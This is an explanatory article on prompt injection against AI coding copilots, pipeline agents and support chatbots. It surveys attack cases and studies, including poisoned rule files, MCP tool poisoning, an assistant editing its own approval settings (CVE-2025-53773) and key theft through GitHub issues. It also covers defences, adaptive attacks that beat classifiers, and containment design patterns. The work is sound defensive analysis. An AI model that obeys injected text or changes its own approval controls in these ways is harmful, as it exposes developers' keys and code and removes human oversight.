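Suppose a developer at the shop asks her copilot to fix a fault in the delivery-charge calculation. The copilot reads the repository, the folder that holds the project's code and its history, then edits a few files and runs the tests with terminal commands. Those commands run under her user account, so they can access whatever she can, including the keys she uses to log in to the shop's servers and perhaps a key for the refund API.

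The first coding assistants had none of this access. They suggested the next few lines, and nothing happened until the developer accepted them.

| Type of assistant | What the program does with the model's output | Worst result of an injection | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Shows a suggestion | The developer accepts insecure code | The developer |
| Chat about the project | Displays an answer | Bad advice, or a leak through an image or link | The developer, in part |
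| File editing | Saves changes to the project | Altered code or settings | The developer, if she reviews the changes |
| Running commands | Runs them on her machine | Stolen keys, deleted files, lasting access for the attacker | The developer, if the program asks first |
| Build pipeline | Runs them on a server, often with the project's keys | Stolen keys, tampered software releases | Often nobody in time |

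A build pipeline automatically runs a series of steps, such as testing and publishing, when something happens in a project. Many projects now use an assistant in the pipeline to sort bug reports or review proposed changes.

### Where the untrusted text comes from

A copilot reads bug reports, web pages, and the code and documentation of outside packages. An attacker can put instructions in any of these, or even in a file's name. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, by Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), mentions a flaw in the editor Windsurf, which copied file names into the prompt.

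Project rule files are harder to handle because the copilot is supposed to obey them, so a program can't just mark them as information to be ignored. They contain standing instructions, such as how to name variables, and developers often copy them from public collections.

The same is true of skills, which are instruction files that teach an assistant a particular task. Liu and colleagues cite a scan by the security firm Snyk, which found critical security problems in 13.4 percent of 3,984 public skills. Not all of these skills were malicious, but anyone with a week-old GitHub account and a text file could publish a skill without review.

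The program puts the descriptions of tools connected through MCP into the model's context before the developer has asked anything. In tool poisoning, the author of an MCP server hides instructions in one of these descriptions. The security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated this in 2025 with a tool that seemed only to add numbers but made the editor Cursor leak private files. The model doesn't have to call the poisoned tool, because the description alone can influence how it uses other tools. In the Supabase demonstration, the hostile text came from a customer rather than the server's author.

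The program can show the developer each full description before she connects a server and ask her again if the description changes, which helps against a server that turns hostile later. But few developers will read 40 descriptions closely, so it is safer to connect unfamiliar servers only to an assistant that has no keys.

### CVE-2025-53773: an assistant that could change its own approvals

In mid-2025, GitHub Copilot asked the developer for approval before running a command, but it could write files in the project folder without asking. One of those files held the project's editor settings, including one that could turn off all approval requests. Injected text could therefore make the assistant change that setting and then run whatever commands the attacker wanted, as Rehberger explains in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*.

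He reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft was already tracking it and released a fix in August. At least two other researchers had found it independently, which suggests it wasn't hard to find. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, the official record, gives it a severity of 7.8 out of 10.

Each rule looks reasonable on its own. Editing files is a coding assistant's ordinary work, and a developer who had to approve every edit would soon stop using it. The mistake was to store the approval settings where the assistant could edit them. The sandbox in ReLeak had a similar fault.

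The program should keep its approval settings outside the project folder, or at least require approval for any change to them. Embrace The Red found other files that need this protection, such as those listing automatic tasks or MCP servers. When developers use several assistants in one project, one assistant may also be able to edit another's permissions.

### The test with 314 payloads

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a poisoned rule file makes a coding assistant run a harmful command. The study used 314 payloads from a public collection that companies use to test their defences. Each payload described one harmful action, and together they covered 70 known attack techniques, such as searching for passwords or creating a new user account.

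The researchers tested Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code 1.102, with automatic approval switched on in both. For each test, a script opened one of five real projects in the editor, added a rule file containing one payload, asked the assistant to tidy up the code and recorded every command the assistant ran.

| Product and model, on the same project | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
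| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 83.4% |
| Cursor with Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| Copilot with Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The highest rate on any project was 84.1 percent, when Cursor chose the model automatically, and the lowest was 41.1 percent, with Copilot. Claude 4 Sonnet followed the payload noticeably less often in Copilot than in Cursor, so the program around the model also affected the rate.

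Success depended heavily on the wording of the payload. In a smaller test with 20 payloads, the standard wording succeeded 15 times, one plainer version succeeded once, and another never succeeded. The developer's request had little effect, with five different requests giving between 15 and 19 successes.

These rates come from an unfavourable setting in which nobody was there to refuse a command. The researchers ran each test only once and counted an attack as successful if the assistant ran a matching command, even if the attack wasn't completed. In a sample of successful attacks they checked by hand, about 90 percent had been carried out in full. However, they didn't disguise the payloads, which a determined attacker would do.

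In another attack, which didn't need the terminal, the rule file told the assistant to put the harmful command into the project's own code, where it would run as soon as the developer started the program. In 277 of 314 tests, the code contained parts of the payload. Blocking the assistant's commands therefore only delays the attack if the editor still lets the assistant write code.

The products have changed a lot since then. In their 2026 article, the researchers repeat the figures for the same versions and don't report a retest, so the rates are weak evidence about today's Cursor or Copilot. Newer models probably do better. All 720 attempts failed in the coding test that Anthropic commissioned, though that test used different attacks and an additional automatic check.

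### Comment and Control: assistants in build pipelines

An attacker has to wait for a developer to open a poisoned project on their own machine, but in a build pipeline the attacker can often start the assistant directly by filing a bug report (an "issue" on GitHub) or proposing a code change (a "pull request"). Anyone with a GitHub account can do either on most public projects.

In April 2026, Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University showed in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) that three widely used assistants could leak a project's keys this way. The attacker didn't need a server to receive the stolen keys, because they came back through GitHub.

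| | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | GitHub Copilot Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Checks pull requests for security faults | Helps with issues | Writes code to resolve an issue |
| Hostile input | Title of a pull request | Title and text of an issue, and comments | Hidden text in an issue |
| What starts it | The attacker's pull request | The attacker's issue or comment | A maintainer assigns the issue to Copilot |
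| What it could reach | All the keys given to that pipeline job | The Gemini API key | Four keys held by neighbouring programs |
| Exit | A comment on the pull request, and the job's log | A public comment | A file in Copilot's own pull request |
| Reward paid | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |

The attack on Anthropic's tool works only where the pipeline gives outsiders' pull requests access to keys. GitHub blocks this access by default for pull requests that come from a copy of the project, but some projects choose a trigger that allows it.

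Copilot had more protection than the other two. GitHub removed keys from the environment of the commands Copilot ran, scanned its changes for anything that looked like a key, and blocked connections to unknown servers. But the commands could still inspect the programs that had started them, and those programs held the keys. The scanner recognised keys by their usual form, so it missed encoded ones. The firewall had to allow connections to GitHub because Copilot delivers its work there.

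Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 but said it hadn't designed the tool to withstand prompt injection. It blocked only the command Guan had used, and he points out that other commands reveal the same keys. GitHub first closed the Copilot report as a known issue, then reopened it when he showed that the product was supposed to prevent such leaks. None of the three vendors had published an advisory or assigned a CVE number by mid-April (Lyons, 2026, *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*), so a project running an older version would have had no official warning.

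An assistant in a pipeline can also be dangerous even if it has no tools. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes a GitHub template in which a model only summarised each new issue. The next step pasted the summary into a command that posted it as a comment. Text from the issue could survive in the summary and become part of the command, much as in SQL injection. GitHub changed the template in February 2026 so that the summary reaches the command as a separate value.

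### Vulnerable pipelines and real attacks

Guan also took part in a larger search, described in *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The team built a program that finds pipelines that include an assistant, works out how an outsider's text reaches it and develops a matching attack. They report 4,174 pipelines on GitHub that an outsider could take over, across 15 different assistant components.

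Few people seem to have tried prompt injection against coding assistants on GitHub. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to an assistant. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen tried to steal keys, 16 tried to make the assistant do something else for the attacker, and 8 tried to get a false verdict from it, for example by telling an issue-sorting assistant that somebody had already approved the issue.

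The attackers chose their targets with some care. Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed an assistant that the project ran, and 9 named that assistant's actual tools or output fields, which the attacker must have looked up. Some attackers may have been researchers hoping for a reward, since 6 attacks sent data to services that researchers often use for such tests.

The true number is higher, because the census left out attacks in visible text. It would have missed the attack on Anthropic's tool, which was placed in a title. Its coverage before June 2026 was also patchy. But when Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks against five models, only one, a small, fast model, carried out any of them, and it did so in 19 percent of cases. Projects often use such models to sort issues because they are cheap.

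Removing the hidden text before the model read it reduced the success rate to zero. This is easy to do, and a project should do it unless its own assistants leave each other notes in hidden comments, as a growing number do. In 10 projects, such notes recorded approvals or skipped checks. Anyone who can comment can write a note that looks the same, so a program has to check who posted a note before acting on it.

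### Pipelines that give outsiders' text no secrets

The shop's developers publish one of their tools as an open project and want an assistant to sort new issues. The assistant needs to read each issue and choose a label, such as "bug" or "question", but it doesn't need a terminal, the shop's keys or permission to change code.

Developers who use a model to label issues can split the work into two jobs. The first runs the model on the issue with no project keys and no write access to the repository, while a separate service holds the model's API key. The second job, which contains no model, checks that the result is one of the permitted labels and applies it with a key that can do nothing else. An attacker who writes a hostile issue can get it mislabeled but can't steal anything. The label also mustn't decide anything important, such as whether an issue goes on to a more powerful assistant,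 because an attacker could then get past that check by faking the label.

If an assistant needs keys, the project can let only its own members start it. *GitInject* (2026), which tested attacks on live pipelines, recommends this for an assistant that anyone could call by mentioning it in a comment. This restriction stops outsiders from triggering the attack directly, but a member may still call the assistant on an outsider's issue, as happened with Copilot.

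Guan recommends listing the tools an assistant may use, because a list of forbidden commands will always miss some dangerous ones. The assistant should likewise have access only to the keys and network addresses it needs.

Keys that expire quickly limit the damage if an old one turns up in a log or a forgotten file. They help less when an assistant posts a key in a public comment, because a waiting attacker can use it within seconds. Developers should therefore also restrict what each key can do, since a key that can only read one public repository is of little use to an attacker.

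### Workspace trust

The first safeguard on a developer's own machine is often a trust prompt. When she opens an unfamiliar folder, Visual Studio Code asks whether she trusts the folder's authors. Until she says yes, the editor restricts Copilot's ability to act, according to Hermes Codex's *CVE-2025-53773*.

This protects a developer who only wants to look at a stranger's code, but it has failed. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in Claude Code that let a project's configuration run code before the question appeared.

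A developer may also trust a project for good reasons and still be wrong. In June 2026, someone used a contributor's stolen account to add hostile configuration files to a Microsoft repository. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that these files started a program that collected passwords and keys when a developer opened the repository in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or Visual Studio Code. Most developers would have said they trusted Microsoft, and the attack didn't need to deceive a model. GitHub responded by disabling 73 Microsoft repositories.

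### Local sandboxes

A local sandbox limits what the copilot's commands can reach, regardless of what the developer has chosen to trust. The operating system enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the model or on recognising a dangerous command. A local sandbox protects the developer's own files, whereas a hosted one mainly protects the provider and its other customers.

A sandbox for a copilot's commands has to restrict both file access and network connections. If the commands can access the whole disk but can't connect to anything, they can still damage files or change a startup script that later runs outside the sandbox. If they can read only the project but can connect to any server, they can send out the project's code and any keys in it.

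| What the copilot tries to do | Without a sandbox | With access only to the project and a package server |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Works | Works |
| Install a known package | Works | Works |
| Read the developer's server keys | Works | The operating system refuses |
| Send code to an unknown server | Works | The operating system refuses |
| Read a refund key stored in the project | Works | Works, so the key shouldn't be there |
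| Put harmful code into the project | Works | Works |

The last row matters because of the test in which the payload ended up in the project's code. If the developer then starts the program in her normal terminal, the payload runs outside the sandbox with all her rights. She should also do her own test runs in the sandbox until she has read the changes.

Sandboxes can also block legitimate work, such as a test that needs a database on another machine or a tool that keeps its files outside the project. Each exception weakens the sandbox, and an attacker can still send data out through a permitted server, as happened with GitHub in the Copilot attack.

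### Human approval

Most developer copilots can require the user's approval before running a command. GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin, quoted in The Stack, could still reliably trick the most resistant model he tested, and concluded that users need to keep watching what the model does.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of its requests. Most requests are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic's later experiment with planted dangerous commands, which 86.4 percent of testers let through, is better evidence. If a second, equally inattentive person also had to approve each command independently, both would still approve it in about 75 percent of cases (0.864²).

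Developers approve harmful commands partly because of fatigue. A developer who has already approved 50 harmless test runs that day tends to stop reading the requests. Many commands are also hard to judge. A request to run the project's tests looks the same whether or not the copilot has just added harmful code to them.

Careful reading doesn't help if the person and the model see different text. The maintainer who assigned the issue to Copilot could have read every visible word of the issue without finding the instructions. Fendley and colleagues also consider attackers who show a maintainer harmless text and replace it after she approves it but before the assistant reads it. The program can ensure that she and the model see the same text by showing her any hidden parts, saving the exact text she approves, and giving the model only that version.

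Many developers respond to frequent approval requests by switching them off. A less drastic option is to approve a list of harmless commands in advance, which reduces the interruptions, but the tool has to enforce the list properly. Liu and colleagues report that before version 2.3, Cursor let some commands built into the terminal bypass its list, even if the list was empty.

A sandbox makes many approval requests unnecessary. If a command can reach only the project folder and one package server, the copilot can run it without asking, and ask only when it needs something outside. Anthropic, a copilot vendor, said in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut the number of requests in its own internal use by 84 percent, which would reduce 50 requests a day to 8. The figure doesn't measure mistakes or show whether people read 8 requests more carefully than 50, though that seems likely.

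The remaining approval requests should be about things a developer can judge. She can more easily decide whether the copilot should connect to a server the project has never used than whether it should run a command with six options. The copilot should ask every time before it sends code to a public repository, changes its own settings or uses a key for the live shop. She can review ordinary edits together before they go into the product, when she would be reading the code anyway.

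### Insecure code and invented packages

A copilot can also introduce a weakness when nobody is attacking it. The security firm Veracode tested more than 100 models in 2025 on 80 programming tasks that could be solved safely or unsafely, and 45 percent of the answers contained a known kind of security flaw. Veracode, which sells tools that find such flaws, chose tasks where mistakes were likely, so the 45 percent figure doesn't apply to all generated code. Liu and colleagues cite user studies in which developers with an assistant often wrote less secure code and were too confident in it.

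Models also recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can find a name that models invent repeatedly and publish a harmful package under it. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. On average, 5.2 percent of the packages recommended by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7 percent for open models. Those models are now old, and current ones may invent fewer names. But if a copilot installs packages by itself, the developer has no chance to notice an odd name first.

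The shop can restrict the copilot to installing packages that its developers have approved. Someone must then approve each new package, which takes a few minutes and happens much less often than a request to run a command. Ordinary code review and security scanners help with the rest. The refund service needs particular care, because if the copilot writes code that doesn't check who owns an order, it would recreate the fault that the developers removed from the chatbot.

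## Filters and model training: how far they lower the risk

A sandbox or a key with narrow permissions limits the damage after an attacker deceives the model. Developers can also try to prevent the deception by filtering out hostile text, marking the source of each piece of text, or choosing a model trained to ignore instructions from the wrong source. These measures are attractive because the application keeps all its functions, but most of them rely on a model to correctly judge text that the attacker chooses.

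### Classifiers, marking and instruction ranking

An input classifier is usually a small language model that scores how likely a text is to be an attack. The program blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. At the shop, the classifier checks what visitors type. For the office copilot, it has to check every email, file and web page before the program adds them to the context.

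Classifiers learn from known attacks and do worse on text that doesn't resemble them. EchoLeak and ReLeak both got past Microsoft's protection with messages that sounded like routine office correspondence. A list of forbidden phrases is even weaker. David C warns against relying on one because attackers can reword a message endlessly.

An output classifier checks the reply or tool call before the program acts on it. This helps because a reply that contains the system prompt looks much the same however the attacker asked for it. The classifier can still miss a secret that the model has encoded.

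Marking leaves untrusted text in the context but labels it. Spotlighting, for example, uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model is less likely to ignore the request.

Instruction ranking trains a model to prioritize some sources of instructions over others. The training examples contain conflicts, such as a system prompt that limits a chatbot to the shop's products and a retrieved page that contains an instruction to write a poem. Training rewards the answer that follows the higher-ranking source. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, trace the idea to Wallace and colleagues (2024) and note that it requires access to the model's internals. A shop that rents its model therefore gets whatever ranking the provider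 trained into it.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence against a fixed set of old attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and change the message until the attack succeeds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attacks adapted in this way. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

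In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly wrote hostile text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the best attempts to write new ones. In the search version, one language model wrote the variants and another rated them from 1 to 10, for up to 800 attempts per scenario. Another version trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning. The team also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

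The table shows results for seven defences with Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard hostile message.

| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks text | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the request | 21% | 95% | 73% |
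| Protect AI | Classifies text | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Classifies text | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Classifies text | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice | 0% | 89% | 58% |

The MELON defense repeats each run with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the model makes the same tool call again, the retrieved text probably caused it. The search for attack texts found some that triggered the harmful call only in the run with the user's request, so MELON's comparison misses them.

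Nasr and colleagues measured the rates in the fixed-attack column themselves. Most of the defences' developers had reported success rates near zero. The search raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, from a reported 2 percent on AgentDojo to 96 percent. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case against StruQ, another training method. It also bypassed Data Sentinel, which checks whether a text distracts a model from repeating a secret word. The attacks succeeded at least 96 percent of the time against each of the last two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, which mainly target users who ask for harmful content.

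A fixed test can be almost useless as a guide to risk. With no added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the standard message every time, yet the search succeeded in 75 percent of scenarios. Spotlighting lowered that to 47 percent, but with the Protect AI classifier added, the search succeeded in 81 percent.

PIGuard stopped attacks best among the classifiers, but the agent completed only 39 percent of its ordinary tasks with it on. PIGuard may stop some attacks only because it blocks so much. A company would probably loosen the filter before rolling it out to staff, and nobody knows how well it would stop attacks then.

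The human attackers and the search both attempted 29 scenarios. The humans collectively broke all of them, while the search broke 69 percent. Most individual submissions failed, and fewer than 1 percent succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting. A defence can therefore stop almost every attempt and still fail when many people attack it.

These attackers had advantages that a criminal may lack. Their search used the agent's output and the classifiers' confidence scores, which the sender of a hostile email cannot see. But successful attacks on Gemini defended by Spotlighting typically took only 14 attempts, which someone with their own copilot account could make in an afternoon. The models are also old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks.

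### Combining layers in a support chatbot

If each defence misses some attacks, a developer can combine several. Ahmed and colleagues built a customer-support chatbot with 500 help documents and three layers of protection. The first layer checks the user's message with a phrase list and a classifier. The second labels each text by source, gives the model instructions for ranking the sources, and scans retrieved passages. The third checks the reply for a leaked system prompt, harmful content or a departure from the chatbot's usual manner.

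They tested every combination on 284 attacks and 224 harmless questions, averaging the results over GPT-4o and two small open models.

| Layers in use | Attack success rate | Harmless questions blocked or altered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0% |
| 1 (input) | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| 2 (ranking and marking) | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| 3 (output) | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| 1 and 2 | 31.5% | 5.8% |
| 1 and 3 | 26.7% | 6.9% |
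| 2 and 3 | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

The full set let through about 32 of the 284 attacks (11 percent). NeMo Guardrails, an existing product run with its default settings, let through 35.1 percent and raised false alarms on 8.4 percent of harmless questions.

Ahmed and colleagues claim that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects, but their own figures contradict this. The single layers lowered the success rate by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 percentage points, which adds up to 79.6, while all three together lowered it by 60.1. Multiplication gives a fairer comparison. If each layer missed attacks independently of the others, the expected rate would be

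$$71.4\%\times\frac{44.2}{71.4}\times\frac{51.8}{71.4}\times\frac{38.6}{71.4}\approx 17\%$$

The measured 11.3 percent is better than that, so the layers do seem to catch partly different attacks.

The false-alarm rate reported for all three layers, 4.8 percent, is harder to believe. A harmless question that layer 1 blocks should stay blocked when the developer adds more layers, so the total shouldn't fall below layer 1's 5.1 percent. By the same reasoning, it should be at least 7.4 percent. The paper's explanation is that layer 2 removes injections before they reach layer 3, but harmless questions contain no injections. At the shop, which gets 4,000 questions a day, a rate of 4.8 percent would mean 192 customers' questions blocked or altered by mistake each day, and 7.4 percent would mean 296.

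The dataset also has a gap, because the sources described in the paper add up to 2,240 attacks while its totals list 2,840. The researchers acknowledge that no attacker adapted to the layers. Twelve of the 32 successful attacks got through because their wording was new to layer 1, so an attacker who kept rewording would presumably succeed more than 11.3 percent of the time. The study is decent evidence that layers help against known attacks, but weak evidence about more determined attackers.

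### The same leak in different words

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) measured how much wording alone affects whether a model leaks a secret. They gave a model a dummy secret, told it to send the secret only to one trusted server, and asked it to summarise a web page that contained instructions to send the secret elsewhere. When the page asked openly, GPT-4o refused all 200 times. When the page presented the same leak as a routine technical part of the task, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40 percent of 160 trials. Two of the eight wordings caused a leak every time.

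The confidentiality rule in the model's instructions made little difference. In a separate run, the reworded attacks succeeded 31.9 percent of the time with the rule and 38.1 percent without it, apparently because the model did not treat the step as disclosure. Forbidding disclosure "in any form" stopped all 120 attempts, but a rule that listed specific forbidden actions without this phrase let 48.8 percent through. A developer who tested only the "in any form" wording would wrongly conclude that confidentiality rules reliably stop these attacks.

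An attacker who already had a working text could easily reword it. The researchers wrote five new versions of one successful attack, with success rates that ranged from 0 to 100 percent and averaged 52 percent. An attacker who tried three of them would have about a 96 percent chance of succeeding at least once. That estimate rests on only five versions, and rewrites of another attack averaged 14 percent. Thirteen attacks written from scratch failed in all 130 trials. A working text that leaks onto the internet is therefore useful to people who couldn't have written it.

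Training a model to resist injection didn't help against the reworded leaks. SecAlign, a small open model with that training, resisted a standard injection in all 20 trials, while the version without that training obeyed it in all 20. Against the reworded leaks, SecAlign failed 32.5 percent of the time and the other version 21.2 percent. These results show that resisting one kind of attack is poor evidence of resisting another. They don't show that training made things worse, because the difference in failure rates is within the variation that Rahman and Kim saw between identical runs.

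A separate classifier did much better. GPT-4o mini, asked only to judge whether a page tried to extract a secret, flagged all 80 hostile pages and no clean ones. Rahman and Kim call this result an upper bound because the classifier's instructions described this kind of attack. They also didn't try to disguise the pages from it. Filtering the output was less reliable. A filter that searched for the exact secret failed when the model encoded it. An improved filter decoded the expected encodings but always missed secrets encoded with a simple cipher it hadn't been built to handle.

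The ChatGPT product did not leak in any of the 48 valid trials, though the model available to developers had leaked in up to 100 percent of trials with the same kinds of page. Something in the product helped, but outsiders can't tell whether it was a classifier, different instructions or a different model. Zero leaks in 48 trials is also compatible with a true leak rate of up to 7.4 percent. The models in the other experiments were mostly small or old, and each could take only one step.

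### Figures from system cards

A system card is a developer's report on tests of its model. Anthropic's system cards include success rates for prompt injection attacks, and news outlets have quoted these rates for several Claude models.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Added safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | "Very strong" attacks by the security firm Gray Swan | 1, 10 and 100 | Unclear | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
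| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Restricted coding environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with extended thinking | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | Unclear | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | The same | 15 | Unclear | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Unclear | Unclear | 0% |

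The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the rest from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

Ranking these rows would be a mistake. Opus 4.6 scored both 0 and 78.6 percent after 200 attempts, depending on the task. Opus 5's 2 percent after 15 attempts also can't be compared with Opus 4.5's 63 percent after 100, because the number of attempts differs and the attacks may too. The only fair comparison between models here is Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 on Gray Swan's general test, where Opus 5 shows a real improvement.

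Comparing attack success rates between companies also requires caution. If one developer publishes a rate for a single attempt with every safeguard on, and another publishes a rate for 100 attempts on the bare model, the second product will look worse even if it is safer. The Decoder reports rates of up to 92 percent for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 on the same test that Opus 4.5 took, but those models have since been replaced.

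The browser agents' record of zero successful attacks is impressive, but zero successes in 129 random trials would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2.3 percent. Attackers also don't pick their pages at random from a test set, so even that estimate may not apply to real attacks.

### What repeated attempts add up to

Suppose an attack succeeds 0.5 percent of the time and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is

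$$1-0.995^{200}\approx 63\%$$

Real attempts are rarely independent. If they were, Opus 4.5's rate of 4.7 percent per attempt would predict success rates of 38 percent after 10 attempts and 99 percent after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6 and 63 percent. The likely reason is that the attack works within one or two attempts in some scenarios and almost never in others, so later attempts are mostly repeated on the hard scenarios. Opus 4.6 with the graphical interface shows the same pattern, since independent attempts at 17.8 percent each would have made success practically certain long before the 200th.

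Later attempts can also be more likely to succeed, because a visitor to the shop's chatbot can learn from each refusal and adjust his next message. If the shop blocks him after five attempts, his chance of success under the simple formula is 2.5 percent instead of 63 percent, but he can open another account and keep trying. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls too, since an attacker usually has to refine his attack before it works.

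Mass mail lets an attacker try many copilots at once. If 10,000 copilots read a hostile email and each has a 0.5 percent chance of obeying it, about 50 will obey on average. But their responses may not be independent, because the copilots may all run the same model and read the same text. In the extreme case, one wording in 200 works on every copilot and the rest work on none. The average is still 50 victims per mailing, but nearly every mailing fails completely and a rare one succeeds against all 10,000. A low average rate is much less reassuring in that case, because an attacker who rehearses on his own account can find the working version before he sends anything, and the employer never sees the failed attempts. The mail provider can at least compare messages across companies and remove the remaining copies once somebody spots one.

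### What false alarms add up to

Suppose an office copilot's classifier checks a million messages, ten of which are attacks. It detects 95 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless messages.

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10 | 9 or 10 |
| Harmless messages | 999,990 | About 5,000 |

Only about one alarm in 500 is real. At two minutes each, the alarms would take a member of staff about 167 hours to review, and the reviewer would probably stop reading carefully within the first few hundred. For half the alarms to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 105,000. A test with 224 harmless questions, like the one for the layered chatbot, is far too small to establish a rate that low.

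The program can block flagged messages without asking anyone, but then it also blocks 5,000 harmless ones. The shop's chatbot can handle this fairly well by asking the customer to rephrase or passing her to staff. An office copilot that leaves a client's email out of a summary does more harm, because the employee doesn't know that anything is missing. The program can instead let the copilot summarise the flagged email but disable sending and web access for that answer. A false alarm then means an extra step for the employee rather than a lost message.

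### Will anyone fix it?

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. David C advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer vendors who explain how they reduce it. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for an LLM. He also fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after websites had adopted databases without protection against it, and took a decade of breaches to bring under control.

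Vendors answer that layered defences can make successful attacks rare enough to tolerate. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who says the success rate "drops to ~0" when a well-trained model is combined with injection detectors and Claude Code's automatic check on actions. The argument has some merit, since companies already rely on spam filters that miss messages, and an attack that fails 9,999 times in 10,000 isn't worth most criminals' time. ChatGPT's resistance in the test by Rahman and Kim also suggests that a finished product can be much safer than its model. However, Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several guardrails combined, though they tested weaker models than today's.

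Cherny and David C can both be right. Cherny describes a rate measured against the attacks Anthropic tried, while David C denies that anyone can guarantee the result against attacks nobody has tried. Which point matters more depends on how much harm a single successful attack would do.

David C passes on a design rule that Willison arrived at in an online discussion, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. In Rahman and Kim's experiments, two measures that didn't depend on recognising an attack stopped every reworded leak. One was an address allowlist, and the other kept the secret away from the part of the system that read the page. The allowlist also blocks legitimate traffic to servers that aren't on it. Keeping the secret separate suits tasks that the program can plan before reading the page, such as summarising it, but working through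 a supplier's email often can't be planned that way.

The shop can open its chatbot before the argument is settled, because its refund limits keep the loss small even if a visitor gets past every filter. It can tolerate attacks succeeding 2 percent of the time, but that rate would be far too high for a copilot that can email the whole client list to a stranger.

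## Designs that limit what a deceived model can do

A copilot that can email the client list to a stranger needs limits that still hold when a hostile message gets past every filter. To find them, a developer can assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker and work out what the program would then let it do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) turn this into the rule that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose assistant can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models, so each of their six patterns limits the tasks an agent can do.

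### Six patterns

| Pattern | How it works | Better suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks an entry from a fixed list of actions and never reads the result | The shop's chatbot |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text | The office copilot |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document alone and returns a restricted answer, and the program combines the answers | The office copilot |
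| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never reads outside text, while another reads it but has no tools | The office copilot |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program for the task, and ordinary software runs it | The office copilot |
| Context minimisation | The program deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | The shop's chatbot |

With an action selector, a visitor can still get the model to pick any action on the list, so each action has to be safe for whoever is logged in. Hostile text in an order record has no effect on the model, because code displays the record without passing it to the model.

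Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate context minimisation with a customer who asks for a quote on a car and adds text meant to win a large discount. The model first turns his message into a database query. The program runs the query, removes his message and gives the model only the query and its result, so the added text can't affect the wording of the quote unless some of it ends up in the query. The customer can still influence which offer the query finds. The chatbot also can't tailor its answer to details the query left out.

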